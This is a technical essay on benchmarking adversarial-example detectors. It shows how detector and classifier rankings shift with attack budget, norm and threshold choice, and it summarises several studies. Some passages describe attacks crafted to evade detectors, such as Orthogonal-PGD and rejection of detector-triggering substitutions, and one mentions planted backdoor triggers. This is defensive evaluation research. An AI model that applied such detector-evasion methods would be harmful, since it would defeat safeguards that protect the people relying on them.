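A stronger attack rarely affects two detectors equally. If one detector's score rises more than the other's as the attack budget grows, the scores can cross. A test at one budget then ranks the detectors correctly only for budgets on the same side of the crossing. Published tests contain such crossings, though some are too small to distinguish from chance.

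### Two detectors that change places

Suppose two detectors' scores on clean texts each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attack that replaces N words raises the average score by 1 + 0.1N for detector A and by 0.3N for detector B, without changing the spread. The first substitution therefore adds 1.1 to detector A's average score and each further one adds only 0.1, while every substitution adds 0.3 to detector B's.

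The difference between a random attacked score and a random clean one then has mean d, the shift, and standard deviation √2. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Three substitutions shift detector A's scores by 1.3, so its AUC is Φ(0.92) = 0.82. The table gives calculated results at four budgets. The best F1 scores assume equal numbers of clean and attacked texts.

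| Words replaced | AUC, A | AUC, B | Best F1, A | Best F1, B | Attacks caught at 5% false positives, A | Attacks caught at 5% false positives, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 29% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 37% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 44% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 64% | 91% |

The detectors are equally good at N = 5, where 1 + 0.1N equals 0.3N. A paper that tests them only with three substitutions would recommend A, and one that tests them only with ten would recommend B. Reporting more measures at the same budget would not reveal that the ranking changes with the budget. Because the scores have the same spread, the better detector at a given budget has the higher ROC curve at every false-positive rate, so it scores better on all the measures.

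The crossing matters to a defender only if attackers might use budgets on both sides of it. Detector A's advantage at three replaced words matters little if replacing that few almost never changes the label. Detector B's advantage at ten may also matter little if readers would notice ten odd words immediately.

### Three detectors in four settings

Raina and Gales tested three detectors at two attack budgets in each of four settings. They wanted to find out why their residue detector works on text, but their results also show how the detectors' rankings change with the budget.

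They ordered the directions in a model's internal representation from most to least variation across ordinary training texts, then kept only five at a time. The classifier was most accurate with the first few directions, while the detector worked best with about the fifth to the tenth. This fits their idea that an attack leaves a residue outside the directions that decide the label.

They expected this residue mainly in discrete data, such as text. An attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, and even a close synonym can have a very different numerical representation. An attack on an image can instead shift many pixel values slightly. To test this, they created a continuous attack on text and a discrete attack on images, alongside the usual kinds:

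- **Discrete text.** The PWWS synonym attack replaces 3 or 6 words in Twitter messages, which a model sorts by emotion.
- **Continuous text.** The attack changes the numbers that represent each token, by at most 0.1 or 0.3. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps that increase the model's error and trims any change larger than epsilon. A real attacker could not do this, because they can submit only words.
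- **Discrete images.** Each pixel value in CIFAR-100 photographs can take only four levels. The attack replaces 200 or 400 values with the nearest permitted levels, much as PWWS replaces words with synonyms.
- **Continuous images.** PGD changes ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs by at most 12 or 48 on the scale from 0 to 255.

The table gives the best F1 scores. "Lowest" means that the residue detector came last of the three.

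| Setting | Budget | Residue | Uncertainty | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete text | 3 words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Discrete text | 6 words | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Continuous text | ε = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Continuous text | ε = 0.3 | lowest | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Discrete images | 200 values | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Discrete images | 400 values | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
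| Continuous images | ε = 12 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Continuous images | ε = 48 | lowest | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Only one of the 12 pairs of detectors, three per setting, changes order with the budget. For continuous attacks on text, uncertainty scores higher than Mahalanobis distance at ε = 0.1 (0.71 to 0.70) but lower at ε = 0.3 (0.80 to 0.85). In discrete text, all three scores rise by 0.04 when the attack replaces six words instead of three, so the order stays the same. Raina and Gales conclude that Mahalanobis distance dominates on continuous data, which is true of every continuous row except text at ε = 0.1.

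The kind of data changes the ranking far more than the budget does. The residue detector comes first in both discrete settings and last in both continuous ones, where its scores at the smaller budgets barely exceed the 0.667 from flagging every input. The order of the other two detectors varies even among discrete attacks on text. In the main tests, each with one budget, Mahalanobis distance scores higher than uncertainty on IMDb (0.77 to 0.75) and AG News (0.78 to 0.75), but lower on DBpedia (0.78 to 0.90) and the spoken English exam (0.75 to 0.81).

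However, the discrete and continuous attacks also differ greatly in size. Replacing six words with synonyms fooled the Twitter model on 77% of the messages it had classified correctly, and the continuous attack with ε = 0.1 fooled it on 73%. But the synonym attack changed the numbers representing the words by an average L2 distance of 50.2, compared with 5.35 for the continuous attack. If the change grows in proportion to ε, even ε = 0.3 would produce a change only about a third as large as the synonym attack does. The comparison between kinds of data is therefore partly a comparison between budgets.

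The residue detector also has an advantage over the uncertainty detector because it learns from attacked examples. A test favours such a detector if it uses the same attack and budget as the training examples. Raina and Gales checked whether the training carries over to another attack. The detector trained on six-word substitutions had an F1 of 0.81 against an attack that appends three words, compared with 0.84 against the attack it had trained on. This is encouraging, but it does not show how the detector would perform if the attacker kept the same method and changed the budget.

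They also repeated their main attacks while rejecting any replacement that triggered the residue detector. The fooling rate fell from 0.77 to 0.23 on Twitter and from 0.70 to 0.19 on IMDb. An attacker might respond by replacing more words, and a test at one budget cannot show how much that would help.

### Is the change of order real?

A lead of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. The Twitter test set has 2,000 messages, and Raina and Gales attacked each one, which gives n = 2,000 clean and 2,000 attacked inputs. With R for the true-positive rate and F for the false-positive rate, the approximate variance of F1 is

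a² × R(1 − R)/n + b² × F(1 − F)/n

where a = 2(1 + F)/(1 + R + F)² and b = 2R/(1 + R + F)². The factors a and b measure how strongly F1 responds to small changes in the two rates.

Raina and Gales give only the F1 scores, so the true-positive and false-positive rates used here are assumptions. If the scores are normally distributed as in the constructed example, a best F1 of 0.70 corresponds to a true-positive rate of about 0.88 and a false-positive rate of about 0.63. The standard errors of these rates are 0.0073 and 0.0108. Multiplying them by their factors, 0.52 and 0.28, gives 0.0038 and 0.0030, so the standard error of F1 is √(0.0038² + 0.0030²), or about 0.005. Other pairs of rates with the same F1 give standard errors from 0.002 to 0.009.

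If the two detectors' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.007, and the lead of 0.01 at ε = 0.1 would be about one and a half standard errors. Both detectors were tested on the same messages, so their errors are probably correlated. A correlation of about 0.5 would make the lead roughly two standard errors. The printed scores of 0.71 and 0.70 are also rounded, so the actual difference could be anything from almost nothing to almost 0.02.

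The lead is even less reliable because Raina and Gales used the best of six uncertainty measures, including mutual information and several kinds of entropy. If all six were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be too high by about 1.27 standard errors, or 0.006, on average. The real bias is probably smaller because the measures are closely related, but it could account for a good part of a lead of 0.01.

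The gap of 0.05 at ε = 0.3 is much harder to explain as chance. Under similar assumptions, its standard error is about 0.008, so the gap is about six standard errors. Selecting the best uncertainty measure would also have favoured the detector that lost, which makes the result more convincing.

The evidence therefore shows that Mahalanobis distance improves relative to uncertainty as epsilon grows, but not that it starts behind. The gap between them changes by 0.06 between the two budgets, again about six standard errors. For a defender, this matters nearly as much as a true reversal. Someone who tested only at ε = 0.1 would see a near tie and might choose the uncertainty detector because it needed less compute or was easier to install, unaware that it would do clearly worse against a larger attack.

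A larger test could settle the question at ε = 0.1. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so using the 25,000 reviews in the IMDb test set would cut it by a factor of about 3.5. A real lead of 0.01 would then be about five standard errors.

### A larger reversal

Yun and colleagues' results show a much clearer reversal. They compared their two-score image detector, RLT (recovery and logit testing), with BEYOND and four earlier detectors. BEYOND checks whether an image and slightly altered copies of it look alike to a separately trained model.

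The attacker in this test knows both the classifier and the detector. The attack, Orthogonal-PGD, chooses its steps so that fooling the classifier interferes as little as possible with evading the detector. The table gives the share of attacks on CIFAR-10 that failed, either because the classifier still labeled the image correctly or because the detector flagged it. The larger budget, 8/255, is about 0.031.

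| Detector | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 8/255, 5% false positives | ε = 0.01, 50% false positives | ε = 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 75.4% | 33.7% | 99.6% | 80.8% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 13.8% | 98.8% | 48.2% |
| DLA | 62.6% | 0.0% | 83.7% | 28.2% |
| SPAM | 1.2% | 0.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| SID | 6.9% | 0.0% | 23.4% | 1.6% |
| Trapdoor | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

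At a false-positive rate of 5%, BEYOND leads RLT by 13 percentage points at the smaller budget and trails it by 20 points at the larger one. With as few as 500 test images, each figure would have a standard error of at most 2.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. Testing only at ε = 0.01 would therefore favor BEYOND, even for a defender who might face attacks three times as large.

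At a false-positive rate of 50%, RLT beats BEYOND at both budgets, but DLA and SPAM swap places from one budget to the other. So do SID and Trapdoor, although Trapdoor's two results are very close. The budget's effect on the ranking therefore also depends on the threshold. The results at a 5% false-positive rate are more useful to a defender.

The attacker optimised the attack separately against each detector, so the detectors faced different images. This makes it harder to explain why BEYOND loses so much more than RLT at the larger budget, but it is closer to what a defender faces when the attacker has studied the system. The results also depend on the attack. When Yun and colleagues used another attack with ε = 8/255 that directly lowered RLT's score, only 21% to 23% of attacks failed at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 33.7% for Orthogonal-PGD.

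### Budgets inherited from earlier papers

For their main comparison, which uses standard attacks, Yun and colleagues took the budgets from the papers they were comparing against. They used ε = 0.05 for Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, 0.02 for PGD and 8/255 for most other attacks. Reusing budgets makes new results directly comparable with published ones, so researchers don't have to rerun every older detector. But it also means that a choice made for one study can shape many later rankings without anyone justifying it again.

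Using different budgets for different attacks also makes it hard to tell which attack is easier to detect. At the inherited budgets, RLT's AUC on CIFAR-10 is 0.9985 for the one-step attack and 0.9947 for PGD, so the two look about equally easy to detect. In a separate test with both attacks at ε = 8/255, RLT caught 84.8% of the one-step attacks and 99.3% of the PGD attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%.

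The first of those AUCs gives a minimum for how much the larger epsilon helped. If a detector misses a share m of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, it misses at least that share at every lower rate, so the area above its ROC curve is at least 0.05 × m. An AUC of 0.9985 leaves an area of 0.0015, so m is at most 3%, and RLT caught at least 97% of the one-step attacks at ε = 0.05. Reducing epsilon to 8/255 therefore lowered the detection rate by at least 12 points. Failed attacks explain only a little of this drop, since RLT caught only about 88% of the images that the classifier got wrong at the smaller budget.

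Yun and colleagues used a different rule for an attack measured by the L2 norm. They raised the budget in steps of 0.1 until the unprotected classifier got every image wrong, which happened at 0.6. This rule avoids counting failed attacks, but the classifier's accuracy had already fallen to 6.2% at 0.2 and 0.7% at 0.3. Those smaller budgets are at least as important to test, because an attacker could use them and still fool the classifier almost every time.

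Their paper does test several budgets, including in the sweep over ten epsilons and the Orthogonal-PGD test. But the main results, which readers are most likely to use when comparing detectors, depend on the inherited budgets.

### Classifiers at more than one budget

Researchers have studied the budget's effect on rankings in more detail for classifiers than for detectors. They measure a classifier's robust error, the share of inputs it gets wrong when an attacker may make any change within the budget. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, propose plotting this error against the budget instead of reporting it at a single budget.

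In one of their examples, every input is at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from the boundary between two classes. The robust error is zero at a budget of 0.99 and 100% at a budget of 1. One paper could therefore report that the classifier is perfectly robust, and another, using almost the same budget, that it is completely vulnerable.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found changes in the ranking of classifiers published by other researchers. They compared ordinary training of a small network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and three other methods meant to resist attacks. The "robust loss" method trains the network against a worst-case estimate of its error. The other two methods push the decision boundaries away from the training images, one in combination with adversarial training and the other for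 several norms at once.

| Training method | Robust error, ε = 1/255 | Robust error, ε = 4/255 | Robust error, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Wider margins and adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Wider margins for several norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training has the lowest error of all at 1/255 but the highest of the four special methods at 8/255. Robust loss moves from third place to first. Some of the differences are only 0.01, but adversarial training's error goes from 0.05 below that of robust loss to 0.19 above it. All three budgets are within the range that papers commonly use for these images.

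Risse and colleagues also examined 22 papers on robustness from three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for only one budget, five for a few, and five for a wide range. Three of those last five studied randomised smoothing, which produces a guaranteed safe distance for each input and so gives results at many budgets. Only one of the 22 papers gave a full experimental analysis without using randomisation.

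Testing at a few budgets is safer than testing at one, but it cannot guarantee the ranking at untested budgets. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. The ranking can therefore switch any number of times as the budget increases.

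The proof puts the two classifiers' decision boundaries far apart, so that each input is close to only one of them. An input adds to a classifier's robust error once the budget reaches the input's distance from that classifier's boundary, so the choice of distances determines the budgets at which each error rate rises. For example, suppose both classifiers classify seven inputs correctly when there is no attack. Four of the inputs are near classifier 1's boundary, two at a distance of 1.5 and two at 3.5. The other three are near classifier 2's boundary, one at 0.5 and two at 2.5. The table counts the inputs that each classifier gets wrong.

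| Budget | Errors, classifier 1 | Errors, classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

Classifier 1 is better at budgets 1 and 3, and classifier 2 is better at budgets 2 and 4. Someone who tested only at budgets 1 and 3 would see a consistent ranking and miss both reversals. Such regular alternation is unlikely in practice, but the proof shows that the ranking can reverse between two budgets that give the same ranking.

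### Rankings at a standard budget

Single-budget rankings remain common. RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust image classifiers, applies AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at one reference epsilon per norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the order depends on the choice of epsilon. It used AutoAttack at ten budgets, with 1,000 images per test, to rank 20 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

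For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking over the range of budgets. For L∞ attacks on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places. One CIFAR-10 classifier led another by 12 points at the L2 reference budget of 0.5, with 71.1% accuracy under attack compared with 58.9%, but the order reversed at larger budgets.

But changes in rank can exaggerate practical differences. At the reference budget for L∞ attacks on ImageNet, four of the ten classifiers had accuracies between 51.3% and 53.9%, and the top three were within a point of each other, so small changes could reorder them. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, although using the same images for every classifier reduces the error in comparisons. Scionis and colleagues also found that only one L∞ pair reversed order above the reference budget,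 so most of the L∞ rank changes probably happened at smaller budgets.

The choice of norm can matter more than the size of the budget. At the reference budgets on CIFAR-10, a classifier trained against L∞ attacks had an accuracy of 66.5% under L∞ attacks and 9.1% under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes. A classifier trained against L1 attacks had an accuracy of 35.5% under L∞ attacks and 52.0% under L1 attacks. Testing with only one norm would make one classifier look much better, although each is good mainly against the attacks it was trained on.

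### What carries over to detectors

The theorem's conclusion also holds for detectors, with fewer restrictions on how their results can cross. Robust error can never fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change, but detection can get better or worse. In principle, one detector could separate attacked from clean inputs perfectly at budgets of 1 and 3 and fail at 2 and 4, while another did the opposite.

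Seventeen of 20 classifiers moved by five places, but detectors would not necessarily change rank as often. Robust error depends only on how far each input is from a wrong answer, while a detector's result also depends on its threshold, the test mix and the traces that a particular attack leaves. In the tests by Raina and Gales, only one of 12 pairs changed order, and by a margin that may be due to chance.

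Measuring the whole range also takes less computation for classifiers than for detectors. An attack can search for the smallest change that makes a classifier wrong on each input, and the sizes of these changes give an estimate of the robust error at every budget. Testing a detector requires new attacked inputs at each budget, because the detector may respond very differently to an image just past the decision boundary than to one far beyond it. The extra computation is a reasonable argument for testing detectors at fewer budgets, but not for testing them at only one.

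Training for one attack budget could affect detectors as it does classifiers. In tests by Risse and colleagues on handwritten digits and clothing images, the robust error of one method changed slope near ε = 0.1, the budget it had trained for. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries to just beyond that distance. A detector that learns from attacked examples could similarly become good at recognising attacks of one size, and a test at that size would not reveal that it had specialised.

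A budget that suits one dataset also may not suit another. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ distance between two images from different classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. A change of 0.1 is therefore small compared with the differences between digits, but large enough to turn some traffic signs into signs of another class. The correct label may then change too, so it is unclear whether a detector should treat the result as an adversarial example.

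A single budget can be enough if the application fixes it, for instance by letting users change only a set number of words. Otherwise, researchers should test at least the smallest budget at which the attack often succeeds, the largest at which people would plausibly overlook the changes, and some in between. If one detector leads clearly at all of them, a reversal is still possible but much less likely. If the order changes, researchers should report roughly at which budget, so that defenders can judge whether their attackers are likely to use a smaller or larger one.

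## Does one threshold work at every attack budget?

Reporting the best F1 at each attack budget means choosing a new threshold for each budget, which papers usually don't mention. A deployed detector has one threshold, and the defender cannot adjust it for each attack because they don't know the attacker's budget. Its F1 can therefore be much lower than the reported scores. Choosing the threshold on the test data also inflates F1, but that is a separate problem that affects tests at a single budget too.

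### What a frozen threshold costs

Suppose a detector's scores on clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attack with a small budget raises the mean to 1, and one with a large budget raises it to 3, without changing the standard deviation. The table gives calculated results at three thresholds, with equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs.

| Threshold | Clean inputs flagged | Attacks caught, small budget | Attacks caught, large budget | F1, small budget | F1, large budget |
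|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 54% | 86% | 99.9% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 99% | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 1.45 | 7% | 33% | 94% | 0.47 | 0.93 |

The best F1 is 0.72 at the small attack budget, with a threshold of about −0.1, and 0.93 at the large one, with a threshold of about 1.45. A paper would report both scores, but no single threshold achieves both. If the defender keeps the threshold at 1.45, F1 at the small budget falls to 0.47.

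The clean inputs are the same at both budgets, so a frozen threshold has the same false-positive rate at both, and only the true-positive rate can change. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 at each budget can also change the false-positive rate, which here goes from 54% to 7%.

F1 falls to 0.47 on small attacks because the frozen threshold catches only a third of them, while flagging 7% of clean inputs. Lowering the threshold to reach the best F1 of 0.72 would catch 86% of the attacks but flag more than half of clean inputs. Most defenders would rather keep the frozen threshold, and the best F1 doesn't show how many small attacks they would then miss.

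*Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) found a similar trade-off on CIFAR-100 photographs. It set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the clean scores and tested PGD attacks of four strengths. Lower percentiles gave a higher AUC against weak attacks and a lower one against strong attacks, and flagged more clean images. An ordinary AUC does not depend on a threshold, so these values were probably calculated from the detector's yes-or-no decisions. That would explain the pattern, because a lower threshold catches more weak attacks but mostly adds false alarms when the detector already catches nearly all the strong ones.

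A single threshold works almost as well as separate ones if attacked inputs always score far above clean ones. If the two budgets raised the mean score to 6 and 8, the best thresholds would be about 3 and 4, and using 4 for both would lower F1 at the smaller budget only from 0.999 to 0.988. *HalluProbe* (2026) reports a similar result for backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. A threshold calibrated on one attack or one model was nearly as accurate on the others. The paper suggests that this is because its method makes backdoored and clean models behave so differently that the exact threshold matters little.

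### The optimism of a threshold chosen on the test data

Best F1 overstates performance even at a single budget, because it uses the threshold that works best on the test sample itself. If a detector gives random scores to one attacked and one clean input, the attacked input scores higher half the time, and a threshold between the two gives a perfect F1 of 1. Otherwise, flagging both inputs gives the best F1, 0.67. The average best F1 is therefore 0.83, even though the scores are random. With two attacked and two clean inputs, the average over the six equally likely orders is 0.77, and it approaches 0.67 as the test grows.

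Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this optimism with medical data. They repeatedly drew random samples from the questionnaire scores of 44,503 people, 10% of whom had major depression. In each sample, they chose the cutoff that maximised the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The sample's true-positive rate at that cutoff overstated the whole group's rate at its own best cutoff by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people, 4.9 in samples of 200, 2.2 in samples of 500 and 1.8 in samples of 1,000.

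Some optimism remained even in a sample of 1,000 people, about 100 of whom had depression. A budget sweep that counts only successful attacks usually has the fewest positive cases at the smallest budgets, so the best F1 scores there are likely to be the most inflated.

Researchers can remove this optimism by choosing the threshold on one set of labelled inputs and calculating F1 on a held-out set, so that chance features of the held-out set cannot influence the choice. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a detector of computer intrusions, picks the threshold with the best F1 on validation data that contains both malicious and harmless activity, then applies that threshold once to the test set.

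But a held-out set does not prevent F1 from falling when a fixed threshold is used at a different attack budget. Someone could choose the threshold of 1.45 on a million held-out inputs attacked at the large budget, which would leave almost no optimistic bias in the F1 score at that budget, and F1 at the small budget would still be 0.47.

### Solar heating systems and a threshold that barely moved

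With enough data, the optimism can be negligible. In *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions*, Ebmeier, Ludwig and colleagues (2025) tested fault detectors on about 25,500 days of readings from 44 home heating systems, including 4,265 days with faults. Their main model had a best F1 of 0.78. To check for optimism, they split the days at random into groups, chose the threshold on all but one group and applied it to the remaining one. Neither the threshold nor F1 changed substantially.

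That check put days from the same heating system on both sides of the split, so it could not show whether a threshold would work on a new system. To test this, Ebmeier and colleagues held out each of the 44 systems in turn, chose the threshold with the best F1 on the other 43, and applied it to the held-out system. The F1 scores averaged only 0.46.

Most of the drop from 0.78 to 0.46 seems to come from averaging F1 by system. A separate test used one threshold, set at the 99th percentile of the model's scores on fault-free validation systems. F1 was 0.76 when calculated over all days together and 0.46 when averaged by system. The average gives a system with a handful of fault days as much weight as one with hundreds. On one system, a simpler method scored 0.40 by detecting a single fault day, while the main model detected none and scored zero.

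The thresholds from fault-free data also changed the ranking of the detectors. The table gives F1 over all days for four detectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises the readings by their main patterns of variation.

| Detector | Best F1 | F1, threshold at 95th percentile | F1, threshold at 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, a neural network that estimates its own uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
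| PCA, error in reconstructing the readings | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neural network that forecasts the readings | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PCA, density of similar readings | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The main model has the highest best F1, but with the threshold at the 95th percentile its F1 is 0.09 lower than that of PCA reconstruction. The last two detectors have the same best F1, but the forecasting network scores 0.12 lower than the other at the 95th percentile and 0.10 higher at the 99th.

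Using test labels for other choices can matter more than using them to set a threshold. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) studies 12 detectors of unusual graphs (networks of connected items). Using test labels instead of normal validation data to choose which saved version of each detector to evaluate raised scores by an average of 8.1 points. The same two detectors led either way, but third place changed.

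### Diagnosing a badly placed threshold

Best F1 can help explain why a detector performs poorly. In *Cross-Resolution Analytic Four-Type Interpretable Isolation Forest (CRAFTIIF)*, Smits (2026) compares the F1 a detector achieves with the best F1 its scores allow. If the achieved F1 is far below the best, the threshold is badly placed. If the two are close, moving the threshold won't help, and if the best F1 is also low, the detector needs better scores.

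Smits's detector had an AUC of 0.927 but an F1 below 0.1 on a set of network traffic in which 69% of the records were attacks. The threshold was clearly the problem, since a threshold that flagged every record would have given an F1 of 0.82.

The best F1 and the achieved F1 are comparable only if both are calculated on the same inputs and counted the same way. Smits calculates the best F1 on stretches of time and the achieved F1 on single moments, after combining the results of overlapping stretches. On a room-occupancy dataset, the achieved F1 is 0.666 and the supposed best is 0.074. A true best F1 could not be lower than the achieved one, or lower than the 0.31 from flagging every moment.

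Even a correctly calculated gap isn't enough reason for a defender to move the threshold. In the example with two budgets, the gap at the small budget is 0.25, but closing it would mean flagging 54% of clean inputs.

### One threshold for five attacks

Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, compared eight image detectors that protect CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. They set each detector's threshold once, on 50,000 clean photographs from ImageNet, with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, and kept it the same for every attack. They then measured false alarms on another 100,000 clean photographs and ran five attacks on a further 5,000, counting only the attacks that succeeded.

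Their own detector, VoteAlign, averages the scores of three small networks that take CLIP's internal features as input. It flags an image only if the average exceeds the threshold and a separate classifier agrees. TTP, the strongest competing detector, compares CLIP's responses to an image before and after adding a border.

The five attacks are PGD with 40 steps, PGD with 100 steps, two variants of APGD, and AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Its CE variant lowers the probability of the correct label, and its DLR variant reduces the gap between the raw scores of the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. The table leaves out two control methods that Wan and Yang built.

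| Detector | Clean images flagged | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 steps | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | 0.053% | 13.8% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 53.9% | 0.3% |
| GeoLID | 0.096% | 22.3% | 26.9% | 27.1% | 12.6% | 26.7% |
| Feature Squeezing | 0.079% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| CSR | 0.099% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 99.0% |
| TTP | 0.089% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 59.1% | 99.6% |
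| VoteAlign | 0.027% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

VoteAlign leads TTP by 4.4 percentage points on 40-step PGD and by 40.4 points on APGD-DLR, where TTP misses 1,251 attacks and VoteAlign misses 16. Both detectors were tested on the same attacked images, and each kept the same threshold for both attacks, so the difference comes from how their scores respond to each attack. Choosing a separate threshold for each attack to maximize F1 would have allowed TTP a lower threshold against APGD-DLR, which could have hidden part of its weakness.

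The order of the other detectors also changes. Defend-CLIP ranks last of the eight on four attacks but third on APGD-DLR. Testing only on AutoAttack would not have revealed this, although researchers often treat it as the most thorough test. Every detector's results on AutoAttack are close to its results on APGD-CE, probably because AutoAttack runs APGD-CE first and tries its other attacks only on images that are still classified correctly.

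VoteAlign had an advantage because it was trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and PGD-attacked images, while most of the other detectors were trained on none. All five attacks had a budget of 3/255, the same budget Wan and Yang used for training. Their results show that one threshold can work against several attack methods, but not whether it would work at other budgets. The attacks targeted only CLIP and were not designed to evade the detectors.

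### How many clean inputs a low false-positive rate needs

VoteAlign flagged 27 of the 100,000 clean photographs, a false-alarm rate of 0.027%. The true rate could be somewhat higher, and Wan and Yang give a 95% upper bound of 0.0372%. At that rate, a test of this size would produce about 37 false alarms on average, with only a 5% chance of 27 or fewer.

A small test cannot show that the false-alarm rate is this low, even if it produces no false alarms. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of no false alarms in n clean inputs is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 inputs and about 5% for 3,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean inputs if none raises an alarm, 4,700 if one does and 11,800 if six do. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes ten times as many inputs.

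Setting the threshold also takes many clean inputs. Wan and Yang use a rule from *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). It picks the lowest calibration score that keeps the chance of exceeding the target false positive rate at or below a chosen level, here 5%. For a target of 0.1% and 50,000 calibration images, about 38 images score above the resulting threshold. If the threshold were set so that 50 images scored above it, the false positive rate on new clean images would exceed the target about half the time.

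For this target and level of confidence, the rule needs at least 2,995 clean inputs. With 3,000, the threshold has to be the highest score, so a single unusual image can determine it. When Wan and Yang calibrated VoteAlign on different sets of 3,000 images, its measured false-positive rate ranged from 0.007% to 0.036%. With sets of 20,000, the range narrowed to 0.024–0.031%.

The rule's guarantee covers only clean inputs of the same kind as those used for calibration. Wan and Yang also tested the detectors on satellite images, using thresholds set on ImageNet photographs with a target of flagging 0.5% of clean inputs. GeoLID flagged 57% of the clean satellite images. After recalibration on 3,000 satellite images, it flagged 0.2%, but its detection rate fell from 84% to 29%.

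A threshold from other data can also be too strict. With the ImageNet threshold, Defend-CLIP caught 35% of the attacks on food photographs and flagged no clean ones. With a threshold set on food photographs, it caught 89% and flagged 0.1% of clean images. VoteAlign caught every attack with either threshold and flagged no clean satellite or food images. Each of these tests had only 2,000 clean images, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.15% even when a detector flagged none.

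### Setting the rate by the alarms staff can handle

A false-positive rate of 0.1% may be strict or lax, depending on how many decisions the detector makes. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) starts from the number of alarms. The study tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, using recorded sensor readings with simulated cyberattacks added. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and 1% means about 29.

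Blakely chose to report detection at fixed false-positive rates before seeing any results, and uses 0.1% for the main comparison. Each site decides how many false alarms it can accept, so the acceptable rate can vary widely. A service that checks a million clean images a day would get 1,000 false alarms at 0.1%, and would need a rate of 0.01% if its staff could review only 100 a day.

The conversion depends on how often a detector makes a decision. One of Blakely's detectors, a neural network that forecasts the readings, gives about one score for every 20 from most of the others, so it raises fewer alarms at the same false-positive rate. Blakely also acknowledges that the thresholds come from the detectors' training data. The detectors may give higher scores to new clean readings, in which case the real number of false alarms would be higher.

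The false-positive rate moves in steps because a threshold can only separate scores that the detector gives. Suppose the strictest threshold that flags anything flags 2% of clean inputs and catches 80% of attacks. The defender must then either accept a 2% false-positive rate or flag nothing. Plotting software would draw a straight line from (2%, 80%) to (0, 0), which wrongly suggests that some threshold catches 40% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

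Blakely therefore reports the detection rate at the loosest threshold that stays within the limit. This matters most at low false-positive rates, where the steps are widest. One detector gave about 11 distinct scores to some 11,500 clean readings, so Blakely left it out of the main comparisons at fixed rates. A defender could reach points on the straight line by switching at random between two thresholds, but then whether an attack raised an alarm would depend partly on chance.

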